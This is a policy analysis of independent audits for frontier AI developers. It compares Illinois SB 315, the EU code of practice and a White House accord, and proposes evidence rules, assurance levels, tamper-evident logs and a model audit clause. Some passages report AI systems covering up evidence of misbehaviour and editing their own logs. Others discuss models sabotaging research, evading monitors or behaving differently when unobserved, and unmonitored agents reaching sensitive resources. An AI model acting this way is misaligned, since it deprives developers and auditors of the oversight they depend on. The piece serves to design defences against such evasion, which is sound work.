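Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of large frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The bill, SB 315, passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026. The audit requirement takes effect on January 1, 2028, and covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations.

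California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act rely mainly on disclosure. Such laws generally require developers to assess their own risks and publish the results, whereas Illinois adds independent verification, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). The three laws are otherwise so similar that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as a de facto national standard. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has endorsed this approach, which it calls "reverse federalism". Developers are unlikely to run separate safety programs for Illinois, so audits there should provide evidence about their practices everywhere.

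Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer chooses the auditor and may pay it, but the fee can't depend on the audit's results. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, which clearly rules out owning shares. An auditor could probably still earn a third of its income from one developer, because the Act expressly allows payment. The Act also doesn't stop a firm from auditing a safety program it helped design, or from auditing the same developer indefinitely. The auditor must, however, disclose the conflicts of interest of everyone involved.

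The auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could meet this requirement by hiring such experts as contractors. METR has the technical expertise, but it might find it harder to show that its audits are consistent with "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which the Act also requires.

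That phrase is the Act's main protection against accepting assertions. American accountants normally use its first half to mean the standards for auditing financial statements, under which a manager's answer isn't enough on its own. If the state's attorney general and the courts read the phrase this way, an auditor that relied on the developer's word would violate the Act. But the Act doesn't define the phrase, and those standards were written for financial accounts. An auditor could argue that it followed the "best practices" of AI evaluators, who often rely on developers' answers.

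The auditor checks whether the developer complies with the Act, which includes following its own safety framework. The framework must cover ten topics, such as the thresholds for dangerous capabilities and the security of unreleased models, but the developer decides what to promise on each. An auditor will therefore find it easier to pass a developer that promises to "consider appropriate safeguards" than one that promises to halt training under stated conditions. Facebook and the online platforms had the same advantage.

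### Access, records and penalties in Illinois

An auditor under the Illinois Act has a legal right to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. METR has never had such a right. But "materials" is a narrow word. The Act doesn't mention interviews or tests of the model, while the EU's rules for platform audits expressly cover staff, algorithms and test environments. If an auditor argued that it needed the training logs and a working copy of the model, the developer could reply that its policies and meeting minutes were enough.

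The developer may make the auditor work on its premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying. These are sensible precautions against leaks, but they could leave the auditor with inadequate working papers. If the auditor reads a log and can't copy it or take notes, anyone who later reviews the audit will have to trust the auditor's memory. The developer must keep the unredacted audit report for as long as the model is deployed plus five years, but the Act doesn't require anyone to keep the evidence supporting the report.

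Employees may also hesitate to talk to auditors. The Act protects safety staff who report serious dangers or violations to state or federal authorities or to certain people inside the company, but it doesn't list the auditor among those recipients. The state's general Whistleblower Act, which SB 315 also amends, may partly fill this gap. After the dismissals at OpenAI, an engineer would probably want clearer assurance of protection before telling an auditor that a safeguard had been switched off.

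Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must describe and justify its redactions as far as it can without revealing what it redacted. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency can request the report, but the Act says they get it "with redactions". Another provision keeps unredacted reports and working papers confidential if the state obtains them, so the legislature apparently expected that it sometimes would. But the Act doesn't give the state a clear right to demand them, whereas the FTC can get the working papers of Facebook's assessor within ten days.

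The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A $1 million penalty is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest developers covered and trivial for the largest, so the publicity would probably hurt a developer more than the penalty.

A developer can face these fines for skipping the audit, breaking its own framework, or making materially false statements about catastrophic risk, which the Act defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The ban on false statements isn't limited to public ones, so it seems to cover lying to the auditor. But it exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. An executive who repeats a subordinate's honest mistake about a model's training may well be exempt, and such mistakes are probably more common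 than lies.

The Act doesn't list withholding evidence from the auditor as a violation, so to penalize a developer for it, the attorney general would have to argue that the developer had failed to get the kind of audit the Act requires. The Act also sets no penalty for the auditor, even for a careless report, although other laws on fraud or negligence might apply.

A developer could eventually replace the Illinois audit with a federal one. The state can accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead if the federal requirements, including those on audits, are substantially equivalent or stricter. The accord almost certainly wouldn't qualify in its present form. Its signatories accept that turning its measures into law may eventually make sense, and the details of any such law would determine whether it could replace the Illinois audit.

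### The EU code's outside evaluators

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers the most capable models. Developers that sign the chapter agree to test those models for systemic risks, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and to have qualified independent evaluators test them too.

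A developer can skip the outside tests in two cases. The first is when the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. The second is when the developer searched early for a qualified evaluator, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and failed to appoint one. In that case, it should allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception is understandable while evaluators are scarce, but it could reward a developer for offering terms that no good evaluator would accept.

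Evaluators must have expertise in the relevant risk, experience testing models, and the ability to protect confidential information. They should get "adequate" access, information and time, but people could easily disagree about what is adequate.

These evaluators are testers rather than auditors, so they can measure what a model can do but can't confirm what the developer says about training or internal monitoring. The code calls for outside assurance of the developer's wider risk management only "as appropriate".

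The developer sends its full report on the model to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these rules, and the public may see only a summary. The penalties are much larger than in Illinois. Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for giving incorrect or misleading answers to its requests for information. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025. Developers that don't sign still have to comply with the AI Act, but can show their compliance in other ways.

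### The three texts compared

| Question | White House accord | Illinois SB 315 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses and pays? | The company hires the auditor | The developer chooses and may pay; the fee can't depend on the result | The developer appoints the evaluator |
| Who qualifies? | Anyone "independent", which is undefined | A competent third party with no financial interest in the developer | Experts in the risk and in testing models |
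| What access is guaranteed? | None | "Reasonably necessary" materials | "Adequate" access, information and time |
| What counts as evidence? | Not defined | "Generally accepted auditing standards", which is undefined | Tests of the model |
| What level of assurance? | None stated | None stated; the auditor reports on "substantial" compliance | None stated |
| What becomes public? | No duty to publish | A summary and a redacted report | At most a summary of the developer's report |
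| What follows a false statement or a refusal? | No legal penalty | Up to $1 million, then $3 million; refusing access isn't listed | Fines under the AI Act |

None of the texts specifies whether an audit must provide reasonable or limited assurance. An auditor may do only a few days' work for an "independent audit", and readers may still assume it offers as much confidence as an audit of a company's accounts.

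### How a false claim could pass

A hypothetical developer's framework says, "Our safety team reviews every new model before staff use it widely." The team approved the latest model on March 10, but several hundred engineers had been using it since February 20. The head of safety sincerely believes that the review came first.

An auditor hired under the accord could interview the head of safety, read the policy and report that the control works. The accord requires the auditor to "assess" the controls. An interview is a poor assessment, but it would be enough for the company to have kept its promise.

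In Illinois, the auditor must describe its methods and "the nature of the information reviewed". One paragraph saying that it interviewed managers and read policies, records and test results would arguably be enough. Readers would learn that the auditor relied partly on interviews, but not that its conclusion about this particular review depended on one. The auditor would then have followed the Act's reporting rules but still accepted an assertion, in this forecast's sense.

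A better Illinois auditor would ask for the records of who used the model and when, and compare them with the date of the approval. This might take an hour. The developer would have trouble arguing that the records weren't reasonably necessary, so the Act helps an auditor who wants to check.

An auditor who finds the problem still has to decide whether it matters. The Act requires the auditor to judge whether the developer "substantially complied" and to describe deviations only if they are "material." An auditor who wants to keep the client could call 18 days of early use immaterial. But if the review was meant to find out whether the model would sabotage the company's work, early use defeats its purpose.

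An evaluator under the EU code would probably miss the problem. It might test thoroughly whether the model can sabotage software, but it would have no particular reason to ask when employees started using the model.

### Who will do the work

The Reuters report on the December meeting, carried by The Jerusalem Post, names no auditors. Anthropic has publicly disclosed the most, naming METR, SecureBio and Accenture as outside evaluators, but it isn't clear that any of them will be its auditor under the accord. METR doesn't accept payment for its risk assessments, so a company couldn't hire it as a paid auditor unless METR changed that policy.

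Accounting firms and security assessors are preparing to compete for AI audits. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) and AIUC, which runs a certification for AI agents, recently announced a joint offering that combines SOC 2 reports with AIUC's certificate. It includes quarterly technical tests of the agents, according to *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026). Quarterly retesting makes sense for products that change often. But a certificate for an agent that answers customers' questions would reveal little about how a frontier developer trained the underlying model, or whether the developer could detect that model sabotaging its research.

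EY's *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (Smith, Link and colleagues, 2026) advises company directors on overseeing AI under the accord. Giving this advice is not improper, but a firm would have a conflict of interest if it advised a developer on its controls and later audited them. The accord has no rule against a firm doing both.

There may not be enough qualified auditors. Few organizations combine accountants' skill in testing controls and documenting evidence with AI evaluators' knowledge of how models misbehave, and the six companies are all looking for auditors in the same month. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on a proposed federal framework, notes that a pool of private assessors would have to be built from scratch. It suggests that government assessors could be faster and more independent,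 since there are only about five frontier labs.

### The criticism and the case for loose rules

Desai argues that the accord doesn't specify who is qualified to do the assessments, what counts as independence or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships and independent reviews of auditors' work, with accreditation where appropriate.

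The article discloses that Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), which makes a similar appeal, comes from the audit firm A-LIGN. Both firms would benefit from rules that favor established assessors, and METR, which has done much of the most revealing work so far, might struggle to meet those rules. Desai is right that the accord leaves these terms open, but the proposed remedy calls for more caution.

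The A-LIGN commentary also argues that a credible market keeps careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. The cheap and often false pollution audits in Gujarat support this.

The administration has made the case for loose rules mostly in terms of cooperation. In *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, Robles (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. There are better arguments for loose rules, starting with the lack of a settled method for measuring whether a model would escape human control. A test that is demanding today may be useless within a year. Strict qualifications for auditors could exclude the few people who can find holes in a developer's monitoring. The first audits could also show lawmakers what auditors can check before they write binding rules. Even Desai warns that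 smaller developers might not be able to afford very expensive assessments.

These are good reasons not to prescribe particular tests yet, but much weaker reasons to leave independence undefined. The conflicts of interest are old, and whether an auditor may own its client's shares or audit its own advice doesn't depend on what the next model can do. For now, the companies and their auditors will settle such questions in private contracts. EU rules require online platforms' auditors to publish their contracts, but the accord's signatories have announced no plan to do the same.

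## How a requirement for evidence could be enforced

The accord, the Illinois Act and the EU code largely leave open what an auditor must see before reaching a conclusion. Lawmakers could settle this, or developers and auditors could settle it in their contracts. They have about seven tools, each of which addresses a different failure. A developer or auditor who wanted to comply only on paper could get around any one of them.

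### A schedule of minimum evidence

A schedule would list the common kinds of safety claim and the minimum evidence an auditor must obtain for each. AI has no accepted schedule yet. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Miles Brundage and many coauthors, notes that the field has no generally accepted criteria that are detailed enough. A first version of the schedule might look like this.

| Kind of claim | Minimum evidence | Not enough alone |
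|---|---|---|
| The model can't do something dangerous | Tests that the auditor ran or repeated on the version in use | The developer's scores |
| Training never included something | Scoring code and logs from runs the auditor picked | A signed answer |
| A safeguard covered every use | A sample from a list that the auditor tested for completeness | The safeguard's own report |
| A review came before a decision | Dated records of both | The policy requiring reviews |
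| A safeguard catches 95% of attempts | The test cases, plus harder ones the auditor wrote | A memo explaining the figure |

A schedule mainly helps against auditors who ask questions but don't seek further evidence. It would also give AI evaluators a checklist to point to when they make awkward requests.

A developer could get around a schedule of required evidence by rewording its claims. "Monitoring covered all internal use" calls for a sample and a completeness test, while "we have a program for monitoring internal use" calls for little more than a document. An auditor could also open only three logs and mark the requirement for logs as met. The evidence required should therefore depend on what the auditor wants to conclude, not on the developer's wording, and the auditor should have to explain why its sample was large enough.

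### The AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), so that readers know how much an auditor saw and how far to trust its conclusion. They call their cost estimates very uncertain.

| Level | Main evidence | What the auditor could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Tests through a software interface, written representations, attestations about training | Gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
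| AAL-2, moderate | Samples of training logs, computing records, interviews, repeats of internal tests | Problems outside the samples, hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Full access to models, records and decisions, with continuous monitoring | Collusion, tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Hardware checks, tamper-evident logs, surprise inspections, several independent teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million a year |

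At AAL-1, auditors take the developer's statements "largely at face value". If the developer said it had never scored the model's reasoning, the auditor would typically have an attestation but no training logs. That is acceptable if the report makes this reliance plain, but few readers will know what AAL-1 means. The proposal recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

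AAL-2 is the first level at which the auditor bases its conclusions mainly on direct evidence. The auditor repeats some of the developer's internal tests, compares release checklists with what staff say happens in practice, and confirms that the model it examined is the one customers use. An auditor sampling training logs would probably have noticed Anthropic's scoring error. METR's November assessment came close to this level but didn't repeat any of Anthropic's tests.

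An AAL-3 auditor stays for years and can examine any system or decision. Someone other than the developer must pay it, and an oversight body can inspect its work. The auditor still assumes that the monitoring works and that at least one auditor involved is honest and competent. AAL-4 is for readers who won't make those assumptions, such as two governments checking each other's compliance with an AI agreement. Neither level was feasible in January 2026, when Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be ready by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027 if serious investment began soon.

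The levels are easy to misuse as labels. A firm that spent four months reading policies could call its work AAL-2, because the duration is the easiest requirement to meet. The proposal's sample conclusion for AAL-1 includes the words "we found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". A developer could quote those words without the opening phrase, which limits the finding to three weeks of testing through a software interface. Auditors should put the limits in the same sentence as the conclusion, preferably after it, where they are harder to cut.

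### When a developer refuses access

An AI auditor that can't get the evidence it needs should have to qualify or withhold its conclusion, as a financial auditor must. This duty isn't enough on its own, since EY could have qualified or withheld its opinion on Wirecard but signed a clean one instead.

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors draw an adverse inference when a developer refuses access without a good reason, meaning that they treat the refusal as a sign that the evidence would have been unfavorable. The proposal cites financial auditing standards as a precedent, but a financial auditor that lacks evidence normally reports the gap rather than assuming the evidence was unfavorable.

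The financial approach is probably better here. Suppose 10% of developers have a serious gap in their monitoring logs. Suppose also that developers with a gap refuse to hand over the logs 60% of the time, and that the others refuse 15% of the time for ordinary reasons such as customers' privacy. A refusal then raises the chance of a gap from 10% to about 31%. That is too much doubt for the auditor to give a favorable conclusion, but it would usually be wrong to announce that the logs were defective. The auditor should report the refusal prominently, give no conclusion on the logs, and let readers judge what the refusal means.

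A developer rarely needs to refuse a request for evidence outright, because it can keep promising to send the logs until the auditor has to sign. A deadline would deal with this. For example, the auditor could treat evidence as refused if it hasn't arrived within ten working days.

An auditor can also avoid being refused evidence by never asking for it. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors register their test plans in advance, mainly to stop them from changing the criteria after seeing results. An inspector could also use the plan to see which tests the auditor dropped without saying so.

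### Inspection of AI auditors

AI auditors should have to keep their working papers for at least five years, as Facebook's privacy assessor must, and show them to a public inspector on request. The inspector could then check that the auditors did the work they describe.

Some developers won't let sensitive logs leave their premises. They could keep the auditor's file in a locked archive on site, while the auditor takes away a hash, which is a short code calculated from the file that changes if anyone alters the file. The inspector could later recalculate the hash and compare it with the auditor's copy to confirm that the archive holds the same evidence.

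The inspector in *Frontier AI Auditing* is a nonprofit modeled on the PCAOB. It could fine auditors or revoke their accreditation, and a government would approve its standards. As a nonprofit, it could pay more than a government agency to attract people with technical skills. Many of its board members would come from outside the AI and auditing industries, and several governments could appoint members, which would make it harder for any one group to control the nonprofit.

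Under the proposal, the inspector could also have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access, similar to the repeat checks in Gujarat. Because there are so few frontier developers, the inspector could examine every audit and repeat a test or two from each. It would have to work faster than the PCAOB, though, because the developer may have already replaced the model seven months after the audit.

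Auditors who are inspected may put their effort into tidy files. A well-documented test can still be useless, as Deloitte's test of its client's discounts was. For each important test, the inspector should ask whether the auditor would have seen the same result if the developer's claim had been false. If so, the auditor hasn't tested the claim.

Creating an inspector with legal powers could take years. In the meantime, Brundage and colleagues want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund public studies of audit quality. One measure of quality would be whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence.

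### Penalties for misleading an auditor

Lawmakers could adapt a rule from US securities law for AI. The SEC's *Improper Influence on Conduct of Audits* (2003) prohibits a company's officers and directors from coercing, manipulating, misleading or fraudulently influencing its financial auditor. The rule covers failed attempts, and it also applies to people acting under the officers' or directors' direction, who can include customers or suppliers that send the auditor false confirmations.

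The SEC has to show that the person knew or should have known that the conduct, if successful, could make the financial statements materially misleading, but not that the person intended to deceive. Mondaq's *Recent SEC complaint highlights potential management risks when communicating with auditors* gives false representation letters and fictitious documents as examples of misleading an auditor. Willful violations can be crimes. In *USA v. Gagalis et al* (2006), the defendants were criminally charged under an earlier version of the rule, which already covered omissions as well as false statements.

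The SEC's rule protects audits of financial statements, so a separate law would have to protect safety audits. That law could cover a developer that supplied a doctored log, or a contractor that vouched for test results it knew were false. It could also cover pressure on auditors, such as a developer threatening to deny an evaluator access to its next model unless the evaluator softened a finding. The SEC says that threatening to cancel an audit because the auditor objects to the company's accounting, or offering the auditor a future job, could break its rule. It also accepts that companies can have legitimate reasons to replace an auditor, so a regulator would need evidence of the developer's motive.

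Penalties would do less to prevent innocent mistakes, which are probably the more common problem. The SEC wrote that it did not intend to punish "honest and reasonable mistakes", and the Illinois Act has a similar exemption. But an executive who signs a statement about a model's training without asking the people who ran it may not have made a *reasonable* mistake, so the threat of a penalty would give the executive a reason to ask them.

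It would also give lawyers a reason to write every answer. Commenters warned the SEC that outsiders might become reluctant to talk to auditors. The SEC replied that the rule wouldn't change much, because it had for years brought cases over carelessly misleading confirmations. Developers have much less experience of such cases, and many could give narrow, technically true answers. A law should therefore also require them to answer the auditor's questions fully, and should protect anyone who promptly corrects a mistake. Otherwise a developer in Anthropic's position in 2025, which had already given a wrong answer about training pressure, might decide not to recheck it.

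### Private interviews with protection

An auditor can use interviews to find problems that nobody wrote down, provided it picks the interviewees from a full staff list and no managers or company lawyers attend. Employees need advance permission to share confidential information, and the same legal protection from retaliation for talking to the auditor that they have when they talk to a regulator.

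A developer could provide all this and still know who had talked. If only four people understand how a model's scoring system works, managers can easily guess which of them told the auditor about a fault. The auditor could interview all four for the same length of time and open with the same questions. It should also look for a record that confirms what it heard, so that its report can cite the record rather than the employee.

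Retaliation is hard to prove when it comes as a poor performance rating six months later. One remedy would be to make the developer justify to its independent directors any dismissal or demotion of an interviewee within a year of the interview. The auditor would have to tell the directors in confidence who the interviewees were. At the highest level, *Frontier AI Auditing* adds rewards for whistleblowers. Rewards might attract false reports as well as true ones, but an auditor with access to the records could tell them apart.

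### Records that nobody can alter unnoticed

An auditor of an AI developer could receive edited logs, just as Wirecard's auditor received false documents. To make edits detectable, the developer's logging system could calculate a hash for each entry from that entry and the previous hash. If someone later changed an entry, every hash after it would no longer match. The auditor would keep a copy of the latest hash each day and would therefore notice if someone rewrote the whole chain.

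An AI system might alter the records itself. In October 2026 METR warned that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehavior, and recommended treating the tools that record their actions as security-critical infrastructure. Without that protection, a model could edit its own log and deceive both the developer and the auditor.

A chain of hashes shows only that nobody changed the entries after the system recorded them. An entry could have been false from the start, and a model running outside the logging system would leave no entry. A developer could therefore present an unaltered log that omits half of its models' work.

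Auditors may also want proof of which model produced an output, because a developer might test a version with strong safeguards but let staff use one without them. An auditor with a stored transcript and the model that supposedly wrote it can rerun the model with the same prompt and settings and compare the results.

Even a correct rerun of a computation may not match the original exactly. Computers round off numbers, so the order in which they add them can affect the total. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But if it adds the two 0.4s first and then adds 100, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101. The processors that run AI models may change the order of such additions depending on how busy they are. *Hawkeye* (2026) explains that these small differences can accumulate over a long run.

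One solution is to remove the variation between outputs. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a system in which the same model, type of hardware, prompt and settings always produce an identical output, so an auditor only has to check whether two outputs are equal. *DiFR* (2025) also describes this as simple on fixed hardware, but predicts that auditors will keep needing statistical tests that tolerate small differences, because developers use different processors and software.

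For instance, suppose that at each word of a 1,000-word transcript, the auditor feeds the model the text so far and checks whether it would choose the same next word. If the right model disagrees on 2% of words and a different model on 10%, the auditor would expect about 20 disagreements from the right model and 100 from the different one, and could easily tell them apart. But a slightly modified version of the right model might disagree on 2.5%, or 25 words, and the auditor couldn't reliably distinguish that from chance variation without a much longer transcript.

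Even a perfect match would prove only that this model could have produced this output under these settings. The developer could still have picked which transcripts to hand over.

### A model clause

A contract or regulation could combine most of these tools in a short clause.

> For every claim that a conclusion depends on, the auditor shall define what the claim covers, test whether the developer's records of it are complete, and choose its own sample from them. The auditor shall report every exception it finds. It shall not rely primarily on statements by the developer, its staff or its contractors. If the auditor cannot carry out a necessary test within the agreed time, it shall state this beside the conclusion and give no conclusion that depends on that test.

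The third sentence extends the rule in Facebook's 2019 privacy order from management to everyone who works for the developer.

Suppose a developer claims that "monitoring covered all internal use in the period", meaning July to September. The auditor first has to define internal use. Engineers chatting with a model clearly count, but agents working overnight or a model still in training might count too. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report deals separately with monitoring during training and tests. It also distinguishes monitoring after the fact from measures that block an action. The auditor should decide whether a session counts as covered if the monitor read it three weeks later.

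The developer then provides a list of 2 million sessions. To test whether the list is complete, the auditor compares it with the computing records. These show 500,000 processor-hours spent running models internally, and the listed sessions account for 480,000. The auditor has to find out whether the other 20,000 hours were idle time or came from a group of agents that nobody connected to the monitoring system.

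Next, the auditor picks 300 sessions at random and checks whether the monitor received each one in full and what happened to any alerts. If 1% of all sessions had gone unmonitored, the auditor would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. But if a single team had run 500 unmonitored sessions, the chance would be only about 7%. The auditor should therefore take a separate sample from the riskiest uses, such as agents that can edit training code. It could also run a few sessions of its own that each include a harmless but forbidden action, and check whether the monitor raises an alert.

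According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the topics of Anthropic's August report include an instance of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. One such case would make the claim about "all internal use" false if it fell within the period the claim covers, even if monitoring covered 99.99% of sessions. The auditor should report how long the agents ran, what they could reach and who discovered them, because a percentage alone would not show that the unmonitored session was among the most dangerous.

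The conclusion would depend on what the auditor managed to do.

| Result | Conclusion the clause would allow |
|---|---|
| Every test done, no exceptions | "We found no unmonitored use. Our sample could have missed a small group of sessions." |
| One exception found | "The claim is false as stated. Monitoring missed the following use." |
| No computing records | "Monitoring covered the listed sessions we sampled. We can't say whether the list is complete." |
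| Only interviews and policies | "The developer told us that monitoring covered all internal use. We reached no conclusion." |

A developer could still try to narrow the definition, for instance by counting only "approved" uses, which would leave out the sessions that matter. The clause can't prevent this, but it requires the auditor to show readers the definition.

### Trade secrets and security

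Developers can reasonably object that every outsider with access is another target for thieves. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that let them run public models at METR's expense. In May, attackers probed METR's public systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but it considered both incidents near misses and increased its spending on security. Attackers would have much more reason to target an auditor that held several developers' secrets.

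An auditor can examine most sensitive evidence without taking it away. Companies planning a merger already let small "clean teams" read each other's secrets in isolated rooms. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes a system of six confidentiality levels. An auditor can also run its tests inside a sealed computing environment where it can't copy the model and the developer can't see the tests. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this, but only on small systems that were not in production, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*.

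Many tests also need less secret material than developers might fear. To apply the clause to monitoring, the auditor needs session lists, transcripts and computing totals, but not the numbers that make up the model. For publication, METR's latest terms on redactions are a sensible compromise as long as an inspector can read the full version.

### Cost and scarce experts

Cost is a weak objection to requiring evidence from the largest developers. Even the smallest developer covered by the Illinois Act could afford a $1 million AAL-2 audit. If developers shouldn't pay their auditors directly, they could pay into a common fund, as Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes.

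Skilled people are much harder to find. Haggstrom's *The situation we are in* quotes a statement that METR and other independent groups feel "woefully under-resourced" and are struggling to keep up with the assessments that companies and governments request. An elaborate audit regime could make this worse by assigning the few people who can find new problems to check old ones.

Brundage and colleagues suggest training academic researchers, who often have the technical skills, and forming teams from several organizations. Much of the work in the model clause doesn't require a leading AI researcher. An accountant or data analyst could compare session lists with computing records, and software could search the scoring code. The specialists could then concentrate on questions such as whether a capable model could fool the monitor.

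Auditors may also turn down the riskiest developers because a lawsuit could cost them much more than they earn in fees. The proposal recommends limited legal protection for auditors that follow good practice. That protection is reasonable for an auditor whose careful test missed a problem, but an auditor that skipped the test should remain liable. Otherwise, it would have too little to lose by staying silent.

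### Box-ticking

A detailed schedule could lead everyone to focus on meeting it instead of on safety. Standards also tend to take years to change, while AI models change within months, so auditors in 2028 might still be testing a safeguard that stopped mattering in 2027.

This objection is partly right, because no schedule could have listed in advance the weaknesses METR's staff found by attacking developers' monitoring. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends keeping an audit's goals fixed while letting the methods change, and says loosely structured attacks are essential. Rules could reserve perhaps a quarter of the auditor's hours for whatever the auditor finds most worrying.

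But the objection doesn't justify having no minimum requirements. Requirements that auditors choose their own samples and test lists for completeness have lasted through decades of change in accounting because they don't depend on the technology. An auditor that honestly meets these requirements will have done more than interview the head of safety.

### Claims that no evidence can yet settle

Some of the most important claims may be impossible to verify at present, such as a developer's claim that its model would never try to escape human control. Cotra points out that it is hard to tell whether good results on alignment tests mean that a model is safe or that its training taught it to do well on the tests. An auditor could therefore confirm every score without learning whether the developer's claim is true.

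The auditor can separate this claim from the facts behind it. It can check which tests the developer ran, whether the developer reported all of them, and whether anyone used similar tests in training. It can't check whether the model will behave the same way when it is more capable or believes that nobody is watching. If the auditor has an opinion on that, it should give it and label it as an opinion.

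Cotra thinks outside investigators should focus on producing new evidence. If they published most of it, scientists outside AI companies could form their own views, other developers could copy methods that work, and everyone could see which evaluators do good work. Publishing evidence takes longer than having an auditor sign off, and developers will want to redact some of the most useful material. Even METR described its methods but didn't release its prompts or code when it investigated the Hugging Face attack.

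Auditing only the parts that someone can check also carries a risk. A developer could collect favorable conclusions on 40 factual claims and present them as proof that its model is safe, when the safety argument depends on a 41st that no one could check. The clause would prevent the auditor from endorsing the argument as a whole, because a necessary test would be missing. The developer could still publish the argument, but without the auditor's support.
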